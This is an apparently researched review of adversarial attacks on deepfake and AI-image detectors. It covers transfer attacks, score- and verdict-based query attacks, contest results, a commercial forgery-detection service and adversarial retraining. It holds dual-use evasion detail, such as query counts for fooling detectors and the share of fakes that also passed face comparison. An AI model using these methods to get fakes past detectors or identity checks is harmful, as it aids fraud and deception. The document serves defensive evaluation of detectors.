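A target that gives every image the same answer always scores exactly 50% on a balanced set, by the same arithmetic that complicated the pooled DFDC success rates. This would explain 16 results of 50.00% in a row. Random guessing would not, because its accuracy on 10,000 images typically misses 50% by about half a percentage point.

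This is also very different from labelling every fake as real and every real image as fake, which would give the target an accuracy of 0%. The full-access attack came close to that.

A target detector that labels everything "real" has the same 50% accuracy as one that labels everything "fake", but only the first lets an attacker's fakes pass as real.

Jiang and colleagues tested each detector's default label with images of pure noise. AEROBLADE labelled all of them real, whichever generator it was set up for, while DIRE trained on ADM images labelled all of them fake. If the targets respond to transferred perturbations as they do to noise, all of the attacked fakes would get past AEROBLADE and none would get past that version of DIRE. Checking this requires the share of fakes that each target labelled real, which can't be worked out from average accuracy.

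Random noise also lowered accuracy considerably in some of these tests. On FLUX images, though, DIRE and LaRE² kept accuracies of about 85% and 75% under random noise of up to 8/255, so at least on those images the transferred perturbations lowered accuracy much more than noise did.

#### Training-free detectors

AEROBLADE is biased towards "real" because it classifies images with a high reconstruction error as real, and a perturbation that the generator can't reproduce raises that error. The error has no upper limit but can't fall below zero, so it is also easier for an attacker to make a fake image look real than to make a real one look fake.

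In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked AEROBLADE and two related methods, HFI and RDD, none of which trains a classifier. They used 300 fakes and 100 photographs of general scenes, and perturbed only the fakes, to raise their reconstruction error. They didn't need a surrogate detector, and used the same altered images against all three methods. Detection generally became no better than chance at a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255.

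The perturbations also transferred between autoencoders, the parts of a generator that compress and decompress images. Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 3.5's autoencoder could still fool detectors that used FLUX's autoencoder.

Demchenko and colleagues point out that the usual labels for an attacker's access fit these detectors badly. The autoencoder is effectively the classifier, and someone who made a fake with an open generator already has its autoencoder, so if the defender uses the same one, the attacker has something close to white-box access without seeing the detector. A detector that uses a different autoencoder may well miss the fake anyway.

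The component of RDD that measures how well a diffusion model can remove noise from the compressed image held up better. It became more accurate as the perturbations grew, because they moved the fakes away from what the model had learned. Including it considerably reduced the damage from one version of the attack, but helped only slightly against a stronger version. Demchenko and colleagues tested this on only 100 fakes, and an attacker who knew about the component could try to fool it too.

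These experiments provide little evidence about transfer between detectors that use truly different principles, because every surrogate and target relied on reconstruction error. Demchenko and colleagues warn that their attacks may not work on trained classifiers, and they leave for future work a perturbation that fools both kinds of detector.

### Changing the face instead of adding noise

Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, attacked eight detectors with fake faces without added noise. Starting with a StyleGAN2 face and a request such as "a face with lipstick", they adjusted the generator's weights until a surrogate model labelled the edited face real. The attack has no perturbation budget because it changes the content of the picture.

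The three surrogates used different pretrained backbones. EfficientNet has 5.3 million parameters and ViT has 86 million; both were pretrained on 14 million images. CLIP-ResNet has 623 million parameters and was pretrained on 400 million captioned images. Abdullah and colleagues trained all eight targets on StyleGAN2 faces before the attack. The table shows how much of its original recall each target lost, where recall is the share of fakes a detector catches.

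| Target | EfficientNet | ViT | CLIP-ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnivCLIP | 4.56% | 4.66% | 12.47% |
| Patch-Forensics | 28.37% | 13.47% | 40.96% |
| Gram-Net | 41.67% | 36.04% | 47.20% |
| CNN-F | 40.06% | 32.23% | 70.85% |
| Resynthesis | 44.58% | 37.39% | 73.96% |
| MesoNet | 44.82% | 34.67% | 76.08% |
| DE-FAKE | 75.76% | 78.43% | 80.04% |
| DCT | 57.43% | 53.41% | 88.35% |

DCT, which uses only the frequency spectrum, did worst against CLIP-ResNet. The edited fakes no longer had the frequency artefacts of ordinary StyleGAN2 images, even though no surrogate used frequency features. UnivCLIP, a frozen CLIP backbone with a single trained layer, did best. DE-FAKE also uses CLIP, but it lost more than three quarters of its recall. It combines the image's features with those of an automatically written caption, and Abdullah and colleagues suspect that the caption makes it vulnerable.

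Some of these losses in recall may come from the edits themselves, such as added lipstick or glasses, rather than from the use of surrogates. Abdullah and colleagues measured the original recall on unedited faces and did not report recall on faces with ordinary, non-adversarial edits.

The comparison between surrogates is fairer because all three faced the same kinds of edits. CLIP-ResNet was the best surrogate against every target. However, its fakes also differed more from ordinary edits by a standard measure of image quality, with a distance of 0.017 compared with 0.007 for EfficientNet and 0.005 for ViT. A surrogate that causes larger changes can seem better than it is, as with NTech Lab's detector in the DFDC study.

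### Do larger pretrained models favour the attacker or the defender?

Abdullah and colleagues also built a detector on a version of OpenCLIP trained on 2 billion captioned images, five times as many as the original CLIP. Attacks made with any of the three surrogates reduced its recall by at most 0.41%. They suggest that this could lead to an arms race, in which the side with the better pretrained model wins. But they tested only a stronger defender, because incompatible software prevented them from using the new backbone as a surrogate.

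The number of parameters doesn't explain the results. The new detector's backbone has 351 million parameters, far fewer than CLIP-ResNet, and the tiny EfficientNet was a better surrogate than ViT against six of the eight targets. The amount of pretraining data fits the results better, though with so few models that could be a coincidence.

Eddoubi and colleagues' results show no evidence that a larger backbone protects a detector. Under their joint attack at 16/255, a detector built on DINOv2 lost 14.7% of its AUC, and one built on a very small vision transformer lost 14.2%. Register tokens, which Musso and colleagues credit with some of DINOv2's resistance, also made little difference. The DINOv2 detector that had them lost 12.6%.

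Whether the surrogate and target detectors share a backbone seems to matter more than the backbone's size. UnivCLIP lost at most 12.47% of its recall in Abdullah and colleagues' tests, where no surrogate had its exact backbone. When Eddoubi and colleagues retrained the same design and attacked it with adversarial examples made on two other CLIP-based detectors, it lost 78% and 92% of its AUC. The two studies also used different images and types of attack, but the direction of the gap is consistent with Musso and colleagues' results.

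Shared backbones probably favour the attacker in the long run. Few organisations can afford to pretrain a network on billions of images, so most defenders will choose from a short list of public ones, and an attacker can download them all. Switching to a new public backbone would therefore help only for a while. A private backbone, or a public one that has been thoroughly retrained, might give longer protection, but none of these studies tested a private one.

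## Contests, query attacks and deployed services: testing the black-box assumption

Most of the experiments so far give the attacker one submission and no feedback from the target. Many real attackers can submit an image, see the result and try again. But they usually know less about the target than researchers who train both detectors on the same data, and a platform may compress or resize their images before its detector scores them.

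### Attacks that use scores

If a detector returns a score, an attacker can estimate its gradient without any surrogate. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, in *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2021), did this by adding a random noise pattern to a frame, subtracting the same pattern from the original frame, and comparing the two scores. If F is the detector's probability that the frame is real, u the noise pattern and σ its strength, the estimate is

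gradient ≈ average over u of [F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] · u / 2σ.

Patterns get a positive weight if they raise the probability and a negative weight if they lower it. The attack takes a small step along the estimated gradient and then estimates it again, much as PGD does with exact gradients.

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack fooled an Xception detector on 94.7% of uncompressed FaceForensics++ frames and MesoNet on 85.9%. It needed an average of 985 queries per frame. Altering all 300 frames of a ten-second video at 30 frames a second would therefore take almost 300,000 queries. If the detector scored only 32 frames and the attacker knew which ones, about 32,000 would be enough. Using estimated gradients instead of real ones also led to larger pixel changes. On Xception, the largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.045, compared with 0.004 for an attack with full access to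 the detector.

An operator can block this attack by returning only a verdict. Rounding the scores should help too, since the estimate depends on small differences between them.

### Attacks that use only verdicts

Hiding a detector's scores doesn't stop every query attack. An attacker who sees only the label "real" or "fake" can start from an image that the detector labels "real" and move it towards the forged image, keeping only the changes that don't switch the label to "fake".

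Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Face Forgery Detection*, found that existing decision-based attacks failed almost completely when they started from random noise, because the detectors labelled noisy faces fake. Their own attack started from a photograph of a real face and adjusted it using an open face-recognition model. With a perturbation limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), it succeeded on 97% to 100% of FaceForensics++ frames against six detectors. The median number of queries ranged from 12 for ResNet-50 and Xception to 114 for F3-Net.

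The attack begins with a search that takes ten queries, so a median of 12 means that the starting perturbation was often nearly sufficient on its own. The face-recognition model serves much like a surrogate, although it was trained for another task. Using it reduced the average number of queries from 54 to 24 on ResNet-50, but only from 164 to 158 on a vision transformer.

A limit of 100 submissions a day would make the score-based attack impractical but would hardly slow this one. The operator could look for repeated submissions of nearly identical images, preferably across all accounts, since an attacker can open several.

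### Choosing among surrogates

An attacker with several surrogates can use verdicts in a simpler way, by submitting a version of the fake from each surrogate until one passes. In the 60-detector experiment, this would raise CW-EOT's success rate from 19.5%, the average for a single surrogate, to 62.6%, the rate for the strict oracle. The attacker needs at most 40 submissions per fake, and often fewer, because they stop at the first success. If they try the surrogates in random order, each further attempt adds less on average than the one before.

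Using the target's responses to choose between versions of a fake adds little when one version nearly always works. In *MS-GAGA*, Ho, Lee and colleagues (2025) made two versions of each fake and chose between them this way. One of the two kinds already fooled a ResNet-50 98.2% of the time and a DenseNet-121 97.6%, so choosing raised the rates only to 99.6% and 98.8%.

| Attack | What it needs from the target | Submissions in the tests | How an operator can limit it |
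| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer without queries | Nothing | 1 per fake | Use a backbone and pretraining that attackers can't easily match |
| Choosing among surrogates | Verdicts | Up to 40 per fake with one attack and the strict oracle | Block repeated submissions of similar images |
| Verdict-only search | Verdicts | Median of 12 to 114 per image | Block repeated submissions of similar images |
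| Score-based search | Scores | Average of 985 per frame | Return only verdicts and limit queries |

Some operators can't hide their detectors' verdicts. A company that sells detection as a service has to give its customers an answer, and an attacker can become a customer. A platform that screens uploads also reveals its verdicts if it labels or removes the fakes it catches.

### A contest with two hidden detectors

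In a contest, the attackers don't get to choose their targets. IPLAB, a research group at the University of Catania, ran one for the ACM Multimedia conference in 2025. Entrants received 1,403 fake images and two detectors, a ResNet and a DenseNet. IPLAB kept two more detectors for the evaluation: a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a DenseNet-121 that works on the image's frequencies. Each altered fake earned points for every detector that labelled it real:

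score = sum over detectors and images of SSIM × (1 if labelled real, otherwise 0).

SSIM, or structural similarity, measures how closely the altered image resembles the original, and equals 1 if they are identical. An entrant could earn up to 2,806 of the maximum 5,612 points from the open detectors alone. The winning score was 2,740. The leaderboard lists only total scores, so a high position does not prove that an attack transferred.

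*MIG-COW* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports how often the second-placed team's attack fooled each detector. The version that scored 2,709 points fooled the open detectors 99.9% of the time, the hidden vision transformer 1.5% of the time and the hidden frequency detector 9.7% of the time. Only about 5% of the team's points came from the hidden detectors.

Even the 9.7% may overstate transfer. Every attack Seo and colleagues tried, including plain PGD, succeeded between 8% and 12% of the time against the frequency detector, and some of these successes may be fakes that the detector would have missed without an attack. The open detectors had caught all 1,403 fakes before the attack, but Seo and colleagues report no such check for the hidden detectors.

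The scoring also gave entrants little reason to improve transfer. In Seo and colleagues' tests, the attack with the highest average success rate on the hidden detectors (7.6%) would have scored only 2,480, because it did worse on the open detectors.

Seo and colleagues also added a third surrogate, a public vision transformer that they hadn't retrained on the contest's data and which caught only about 70% of the fakes. Their attack's success rate against the hidden vision transformer fell from 3.5% to 1.5%, even though the new surrogate was also a vision transformer. They conclude that a poor detector makes a poor surrogate, however different its architecture. But two of the four attacks they tested transferred slightly better on average with the third surrogate, so the effect seems to depend on how an attack combines its surrogates.

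The winning team may have achieved much more transfer. Battiato, Casu and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, the organisers' account of the contest, that this team altered the fakes through a diffusion model's compressed representation instead of changing pixels directly. They give SSIM values of 0.74 to 0.93 for the top three teams. The 0.74 is probably the winners', since Seo and colleagues scored 0.92 and the third-placed team, Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025), chose noise perturbations partly because these preserved the image well.

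If 0.74 was their average, fooling both open detectors on every image would have earned them only 2,076 points. To reach 2,740, they would also have had to fool the hidden detectors in at least 32% of attempts. This inference from the totals suggests that entrants could do better than the runner-up's low rates.

### Transfer without feedback in 2026

*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the contest's images to test transfer from three convolutional surrogates to two transformers. The attacker must choose the final version of each fake using only the surrogates, and the target then scores it once.

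| Images | Surrogates | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low quality | 100% | 44.3% | 40.8% |
| High quality | 100% | 32.1% | 28.7% |

The gap between surrogate and target success is therefore 56 to 71 percentage points. A PGD version of AutoAttack had a success rate of at most 19.6%. Ho and colleagues' method, which had fooled convolutional targets about 99% of the time, fooled ViT-B/16 6.1% of the time and Swin-B 4.9% of the time with the low-quality images. The loss of feedback can't explain much of the drop, because picking between versions had added only about one point. The change from convolutional targets to transformers probably matters more, though the attack settings may also have differed.

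The 44.3% is hard to reconcile with the reported SSIM scores, however. On the low-quality images, all the examples fooled the surrogates, and Korgialas and colleagues report an average SSIM of about 0.98 for them, but 0.69 for the 44.3% that also fooled ViT-B/16. If these were the same examples, the remaining 55.7% would need an average SSIM of about 1.2, above the maximum of 1. The high-quality results have the same inconsistency. Either the figures contain an error or the team counted different versions of an image for different detectors. If the team used the target's outputs to choose those versions, 44.3% is the success rate when choosing among several candidates, and a single blind submission would succeed less often.

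Korgialas and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may also have aided transfer, because all five detectors trained on the same images and started from ImageNet weights. On 200 fakes from a preview version of DFDC, which none of the detectors had trained on, the success rates were lower, at 30.5% for ViT-B/16 and 27.5% for Swin-B.

### Compression, resizing and screenshots

EoT helped perturbations survive compression in the tests described earlier, but it also made them larger. Hussain and colleagues repeated the comparison with the largest change limited to 0.008 for both attacks. With full access to an Xception detector, the plain attack succeeded on 74.7% of JPEG-compressed frames and EoT on 85.0%. Averaging over transformations therefore helps even when it doesn't make the perturbations larger, but the gain is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 40 without the size limit.

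JPEG compression did more harm to their score-based attack, cutting its success rate on Xception from 94.7% to 63.7%. Adding EoT raised the rate to 83.9% but increased the average number of queries to 2,153 per frame. Against a detector that classifies seven frames together, compression cut the success rate from 88.0% to 24.4%, and EoT raised it only to 51.0%.

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, simulated resizing, compression and screenshots while computing their perturbations. They had full access to the target, a general AI-image detector built on a frozen CLIP backbone. They changed only a strip covering 22% of the image's height, where a meme might have its caption. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the share of fakes that passed as real rose from 5.5% to 78%.

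That 78% doesn't fit the 88.5% accuracy reported for the same test. If half the images are fake, as in Budhkar and colleagues' dataset, and 78% of the fakes pass, accuracy can't exceed 61%. Their other test, which added a single perturbation to every fake, is more believable because its figures are consistent. In it, 34.5% of fakes passed. They don't compare either attack with one made without simulating processing, so their results show that a perturbation can survive simulated processing but not how much the simulation helped.

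Korgialas and colleagues tested processing and transfer together, which none of these other tests did. Their target model randomly resized each image and averaged its predictions over five versions, which lowered the attack's success rate on ViT-B/16 from 44.3% to 27.6% for the low-quality images. The attack was not designed for this defence, and an attacker who expected it could probably use EoT to regain some of the lost success rate.

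The second edition of the contest tested the combination on a larger scale. According to IPLAB's *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, the 2026 entrants received 1,600 fakes and two open detectors. IPLAB applied random compression and processing like that of social media before scoring the entries. The contest page lists the total as eight detectors in one place and six in another, so either six or four were hidden.

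The top two teams scored 5,562 and 4,726, while the third scored 2,846. If each fooled detector earned at most one point per image, as in 2025, a team could earn at most 3,200 points from the open detectors. The winners must then have fooled the hidden detectors at least 25% of the time if there were six of them, or 37% if there were four. For the runners-up, the minimum is 16% or 24%. Every other team could have earned its score from the open detectors alone.

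These minimum rates are for complete entries after processing, and compression alone may have led some detectors to label fakes as real. Without scores for unaltered fakes put through the same processing, it's impossible to tell how many successes came from the perturbations.

### Commercial services

Commercial services are harder to study because researchers don't know how the provider trained its model or what happens to an image before classification. In 2022, Mao and colleagues made 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks, object recognition and gender recognition, using 180 combinations of surrogate and attack settings. On average, the examples transferred poorly to four commercial services, although every type of attack had some success. No surrogate architecture was consistently best, and single-step attacks such as FGSM transferred better than iterative ones.

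They also found that pushing the surrogate's raw output further past the decision boundary often failed to improve transfer. The margin between its final probabilities was a better predictor of transfer. The advice to aim for high-confidence mistakes therefore needs qualifying, because a larger margin on the surrogate doesn't always carry over to the target.

Chen and colleagues tested their attack on a Tencent face forgery detection service, using 100 frames from FaceForensics++. They allowed up to 1,000 queries per frame and used the service's score only to get a "real" or "fake" verdict, with a cut-off of 0.5. The attack succeeded on 66% of frames with a perturbation budget of about 16/255 and on 75% with about 32/255. The median was again 12 queries. An older verdict-only attack failed on every frame because its starting images turned black and the service could no longer find a face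 in them.

Someone trying to get through an identity check also needs the altered fake to match the right person. When Chen and colleagues submitted the fakes that had fooled the detector to Tencent's face-comparison service, only 38% still matched at the smaller budget and 27% at the larger one. So about 25% and 20% of all frames passed both the detector and the face comparison. If a fake is meant to deceive people on social media, the share that fooled the detector matters more, as long as they still recognise the face.

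The Tencent result is from 2023, and the service may have changed since. The attack could query the detector, so the result doesn't measure how often a perturbation made on a different detector would work on the first try.

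## Retraining experiments: what happens to the target's error rate

An operator has to change the detector itself to stop adversarial examples that transfer on the first attempt, because limiting queries and hiding scores have no effect on them. The usual method is adversarial training, which means training the detector on correctly labeled adversarial examples.

The effect of retraining depends heavily on the test. In the most detailed experiment on face forgery detectors, the most thorough retraining cut the average success rate of transferred attacks from 69% to 6% on one dataset, but on another the rate stayed at about 56%.

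### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image. In the formulation that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the weights θ should minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label of image x. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack:

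1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run FGSM or PGD on the current network to get a perturbation for each image.
3. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, keeping their original labels. Many versions include the clean images too.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new perturbations on the updated network.

A simpler version adds adversarial examples to the training set and retrains the network. *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades* (2018) describes both approaches. If the examples are computed only once, they gradually stop being the worst case, because training changes the network they were made for.

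Even fresh examples can make a network seem more robust than it is if they come from a single-step attack. FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, so a network can lower its loss on FGSM examples by making that gradient misleading. Suppose the loss rises as a pixel's value increases. Training could add a tiny kink at the original value, where the loss briefly falls instead. FGSM would then lower the pixel value, which does no damage, but a better attack could still raise it far enough to reach the high loss. *Hardening Deep Neural Networks* links the failure of many early versions of adversarial training to sharp bends like this in the loss around the training images.

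As a remedy, Florian Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking the examples from other networks in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). To train a network F, the defender first trains, say, three others with different settings, computes FGSM examples on each, and adds these to F's training data. Changing F's weights doesn't affect the other networks' gradients, so training can't lower F's loss by distorting them. Because adversarial examples transfer, those that fool the other three networks will probably fool F as well, which makes them a reasonable approximation of F's worst case, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

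Tramèr and colleagues expected this method to work better than standard adversarial training against black-box attacks. However, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that it converges more slowly and gives slightly lower accuracy. An attack called R+FGSM, which takes a small random step before computing the gradient, can still fool the resulting networks.

### Five detectors, three attacks and eleven retraining strategies

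Serrano and colleagues retrained five detectors from DeepfakeBench. Besides plain Xception, they used two spatial detectors and two frequency detectors:

- **UCF** tries to separate the traces that all forgery methods share from the content of the picture.
- **RECCE** learns to reconstruct faces as well as classify them.
- **SPSL** looks for distortions in the phase of the frequency spectrum.
- **SRM** adds filters that pick out high-frequency noise.

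The team trained all five on FaceForensics++, keeping frames from the same video out of different splits.

The three attacks were FGSM, PGD and FPBA, each with a budget of 9/255. FPBA was designed for detectors of generated images. At each step it applies several random changes to the image's frequency spectrum. It also uses several variants of the surrogate.

Each detector was retrained from scratch on a mix of 80% clean and 20% adversarial images. Seven of the eleven strategies used examples made on the detector's own architecture, with one attack, two attacks or all three. The other four used examples from several architectures, with one attack or all three. The adversarial share stayed at 20% in every strategy, so in the most varied one each combination of attack and architecture supplied less than 2% of the training images.

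Serrano and colleagues sorted the tests using a scheme from Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. The name stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, meaning the proportions of the two classes. An attacker's surrogate can match or differ from the target in each of the three, which gives eight cases. Serrano and colleagues kept the balance matched and used the remaining four. Before any retraining, the success rates were:

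| Surrogate and images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Different model, FaceForensics++ | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% | 68.7% |
| Same model, Celeb-DF | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| Different model, Celeb-DF | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% | 55.8% |

The two Celeb-DF rows cover unfamiliar fakes, but not an attacker who trained the surrogate on different data from the defender's. Serrano and colleagues trained every surrogate and every target on FaceForensics++, and took only the images under attack from Celeb-DF. In the original scheme, Alecci and colleagues collected one set of photographs through Google and another through Bing so that the attacker and the defender could train on different data.

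The 65.1% ASR on Celeb-DF is also odd. PGD used the gradients of the network it was attacking, as it did when it reached 99.6% on FaceForensics++. A white-box attack shouldn't lose a third of its successes just because the faces come from another dataset. With all three attacks, examples made on other detectors succeeded slightly more often than the white-box ones. Perhaps most perturbed Celeb-DF images got the same label whatever the surrogate, as seems to have happened in some of the tests on reconstruction-based detectors. The ASR would then depend mainly on the mix of real and fake images.

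### Large gains on familiar data

The next table gives the ASR after retraining, averaged over the three attacks and five detectors. It leaves out the strategies with two attacks.

| Retraining examples | Same model, FaceForensics++ | Different model, FaceForensics++ | Same model, Celeb-DF | Different model, Celeb-DF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
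| PGD, several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FGSM, own architecture | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FGSM, several architectures | 31.0% | 25.1% | 58.8% | 55.7% |
| FPBA, own architecture | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| FPBA, several architectures | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three, own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

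On FaceForensics++, every retraining strategy substantially reduced the attack success rate. Against a different model, the rate fell from 68.7% to 34.2% after retraining on PGD examples from the detector's own architecture, to 14.4% with PGD examples from several architectures, and to 6.2% with all attacks and architectures.

Retraining also did little harm to detection on clean images. AUC on FaceForensics++ was 0.954 before retraining and between 0.943 and 0.955 afterwards. On Celeb-DF it rose slightly, from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829.

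However, all the test examples came from attacks on the original detectors, so every attack in the table is a fixed attack, including those in the "same model" columns. The 1.1% is the success rate of these old examples against a retrained detector. An attacker with white-box access to the retrained detector could compute new examples from its gradients, but nobody tried this.

The first two columns also suggest that the detectors learned to handle particular perturbations rather than becoming robust in general. Before retraining, examples from the same model succeeded more often than examples from other detectors, but after retraining on examples from the detector's own architecture, they succeeded less often in all four strategies. With all three attacks, for instance, they succeeded 1.1% of the time, compared with 20.1% for examples from other detectors.

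The 6.2% error rate has a similar limitation. The same detectors supplied the training and test examples, so the defender had already trained against the attacker's exact surrogate. Only the strategies that used a detector's own architecture were tested against an unfamiliar surrogate. The best of those in the table reached 20.1%, which is still a large improvement on 68.7% and is probably the better guide for an operator who doesn't know which surrogate an attacker will choose.

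### Attacks missing from the training data

The averages over three attacks hide large differences. Serrano and colleagues' appendix gives separate rates for each attack and detector in the "same model" case on FaceForensics++. Averaged over the five detectors, they are:

| Retrained on | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
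| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| The two attacks other than the one tested | 29.7% | 29.7% | 35.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Retraining on one attack almost completely stops that attack, but the others still succeed 29% to 52% of the time. PGD is the most useful of the three to train on. It is usually a stronger version of FGSM, yet detectors that were almost perfect against PGD still failed on 31% of FGSM examples, which is more evidence that they learned to recognise specific patterns.

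Adding a second attack to the training data only sometimes helped detectors resist a third. PGD succeeded about half the time after retraining on FGSM or FPBA alone, and 29.7% of the time after retraining on both. But FPBA succeeded slightly more often against detectors retrained on PGD and FGSM together (35.7%) than against those retrained on PGD alone (29.5%). FGSM made up half of the adversarial images in the combined training data, which may have left too few PGD examples.

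Some detectors also benefited more than others. After FGSM retraining, PGD fooled SRM only 7.9% of the time but fooled each of the other four detectors at least 51.8% of the time. Under the most varied strategy, FPBA still fooled SPSL 21.4% of the time and FGSM fooled SRM 19.4% of the time. Serrano and colleagues suspect that too many attacks and surrogates can harm training.

PGD retraining is reported to cut the target's error rate from 99.6% to 20.2%, but the first figure is for PGD alone and the second is an average over all three attacks. Measured the same way before and after retraining, the error rate falls from 99.6% to 0.1% for PGD and from 85.7% to 20.2% for the average.

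### Little or no gain on unfamiliar faces

The benefit of retraining nearly disappeared on Celeb-DF. Against a different model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 55.8% before retraining and 57.0% after retraining on examples from all attacks and architectures. Retraining on FGSM examples raised it to 66.0%. The lowest ASR, 48.9%, came from retraining on FPBA examples made on several architectures. Of the eight retraining strategies in the main table, four lowered the ASR and four raised it.

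In all four comparisons, examples from several architectures did better than examples from one, by 2.8 to 10.3 points. Using diverse surrogates therefore seems to help on unfamiliar faces too, though not enough to make the detectors safe. Serrano and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Retrained detectors did worse against attacks missing from their training data. On Celeb-DF, FPBA examples from a different model fooled detectors retrained on PGD and FGSM 66.2% of the time, up from 51.5% before retraining. PGD and FGSM also succeeded more often when each was the missing attack, whether the examples came from the same model or a different one.

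Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors overfit to the patterns of adversarial examples made from FaceForensics++. Retraining could also move the scores of Celeb-DF images across the threshold, which would change the ASR without making the detector any worse at telling real from fake. Publishing the AUC under attack would help separate these explanations. The ASR in this experiment also includes images that the detector would have misclassified without the attack, so part of each Celeb-DF rate is ordinary error.

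#### A misleading mitigation rate

Serrano and colleagues also report an attack mitigation rate (AMR), which is the relative fall in the ASR:

AMR = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before.

A positive AMR should mean that retraining helped. But in the "same model" case on Celeb-DF, PGD retraining raised the average ASR from 53.0% to 58.4%, and the reported AMR is +10.3%. The formula gives −10.2% for those averages. FPBA retraining lowered the ASR to 47.5% in the same case, but the reported AMR is −4.4%.

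This is probably because the team calculated the AMR for each detector and attack and then averaged the results. Suppose retraining raises one ASR from 80% to 96% and lowers another from 20% to 10%. The average ASR rises from 50% to 53%, but the two AMRs are −20% and +50%, which average +15%. In the average AMR, a small improvement against a weak attack can outweigh a larger deterioration against a strong one. The average ASR better reflects how many attacks succeed.

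### When the defender knows exactly what is coming

Liu and colleagues made the test even more favourable to the defender by retraining six detectors separately against each attack, using samples of that attack. Five of the six were transfer targets for PGD examples made on Xception. Those five caught 24% of the examples without any defence, 48% after training on blurred, cropped, compressed and noisy images, and 74% after training on PGD examples. They still caught 90% of clean fakes.

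(The averages that Liu and colleagues quote in their text are higher than those in their tables. These figures come from the tables.)

Liu and colleagues retrained six detectors on fakes that their attack network had repainted to remove forgery traces, and the detectors did much worse. They then caught 60% of repainted fakes and 67% of untouched ones, compared with 91% of untouched fakes before retraining. Xception's detection rate on untouched fakes fell from 99.9% to 60.2%. Liu and colleagues think the repainted fakes are so close to real photographs that labelling them "fake" confuses the detector during training. They point out that an attacker might exploit this by slipping such images into a defender's training data.

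Retraining on PGD examples causes much less of this problem, probably because PGD adds a pattern to the fake and leaves most of the original traces in place.

### An attacker who also retrains

An adaptive attacker adapts the attack to the defence. Abdullah and colleagues tested a simple form of this with their attack that edits a face instead of adding noise. They first made a set of adversarial fakes with CLIP-ResNet, their best surrogate, and used them to retrain both the surrogate and three of the detectors that had been comparatively robust. They then made 1,000 new fakes with the retrained surrogate and tested the retrained detectors on them.

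| Detector | Recall lost before retraining | Recall lost after both sides retrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gram-Net | 47.20% | 3.43% |
| UnivCLIP | 12.47% | 1.12% |
| Patch-Forensics | 40.96% | 15.57% |

The results are encouraging, but the two columns use different fakes. Those in the first column come from the original surrogate, and Abdullah and colleagues didn't test the new fakes on the original detectors, so the new attack might have been weaker. It did change the images less, with a distance from ordinary edits of 0.010 instead of 0.017.

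A later study makes that explanation less likely. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, ran both sets of fakes through D³, a newer detector that had not trained on either. It was 78.8% accurate on the set from the original surrogate and 75.2% accurate on the set from the retrained one. At least for D³, the second round of fakes was no easier to detect, so retraining probably explains most of the improvement in Abdullah and colleagues' test.

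The attacker's adaptation was rather limited. Both sides trained on the same adversarial fakes, which came from the attacker's own generator and surrogate. Abdullah and colleagues justify this by assuming that a defender can collect such fakes after deployment. A real defender would first have to recognise them, and the attacker could meanwhile change the generator or the surrogate's backbone. Abdullah and colleagues recommend adversarial training only as an immediate measure, because an attacker who adapts in another way might still defeat it.

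### A new attack on the retrained network

Jiang and colleagues used a stricter test on DIRE and LaRE², two detectors that use reconstruction error to identify generated images. They attacked each detector after adversarial training, with full access to its new weights, using 100 steps of PGD with adaptive step sizes and a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | Images from | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
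| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIRE | ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| DIRE | FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| DIRE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% |
| DIRE | VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% |
| LaRE² | ADM | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| LaRE² | FLUX | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| LaRE² | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| LaRE² | VQDM | 75.5% | 38.5% |

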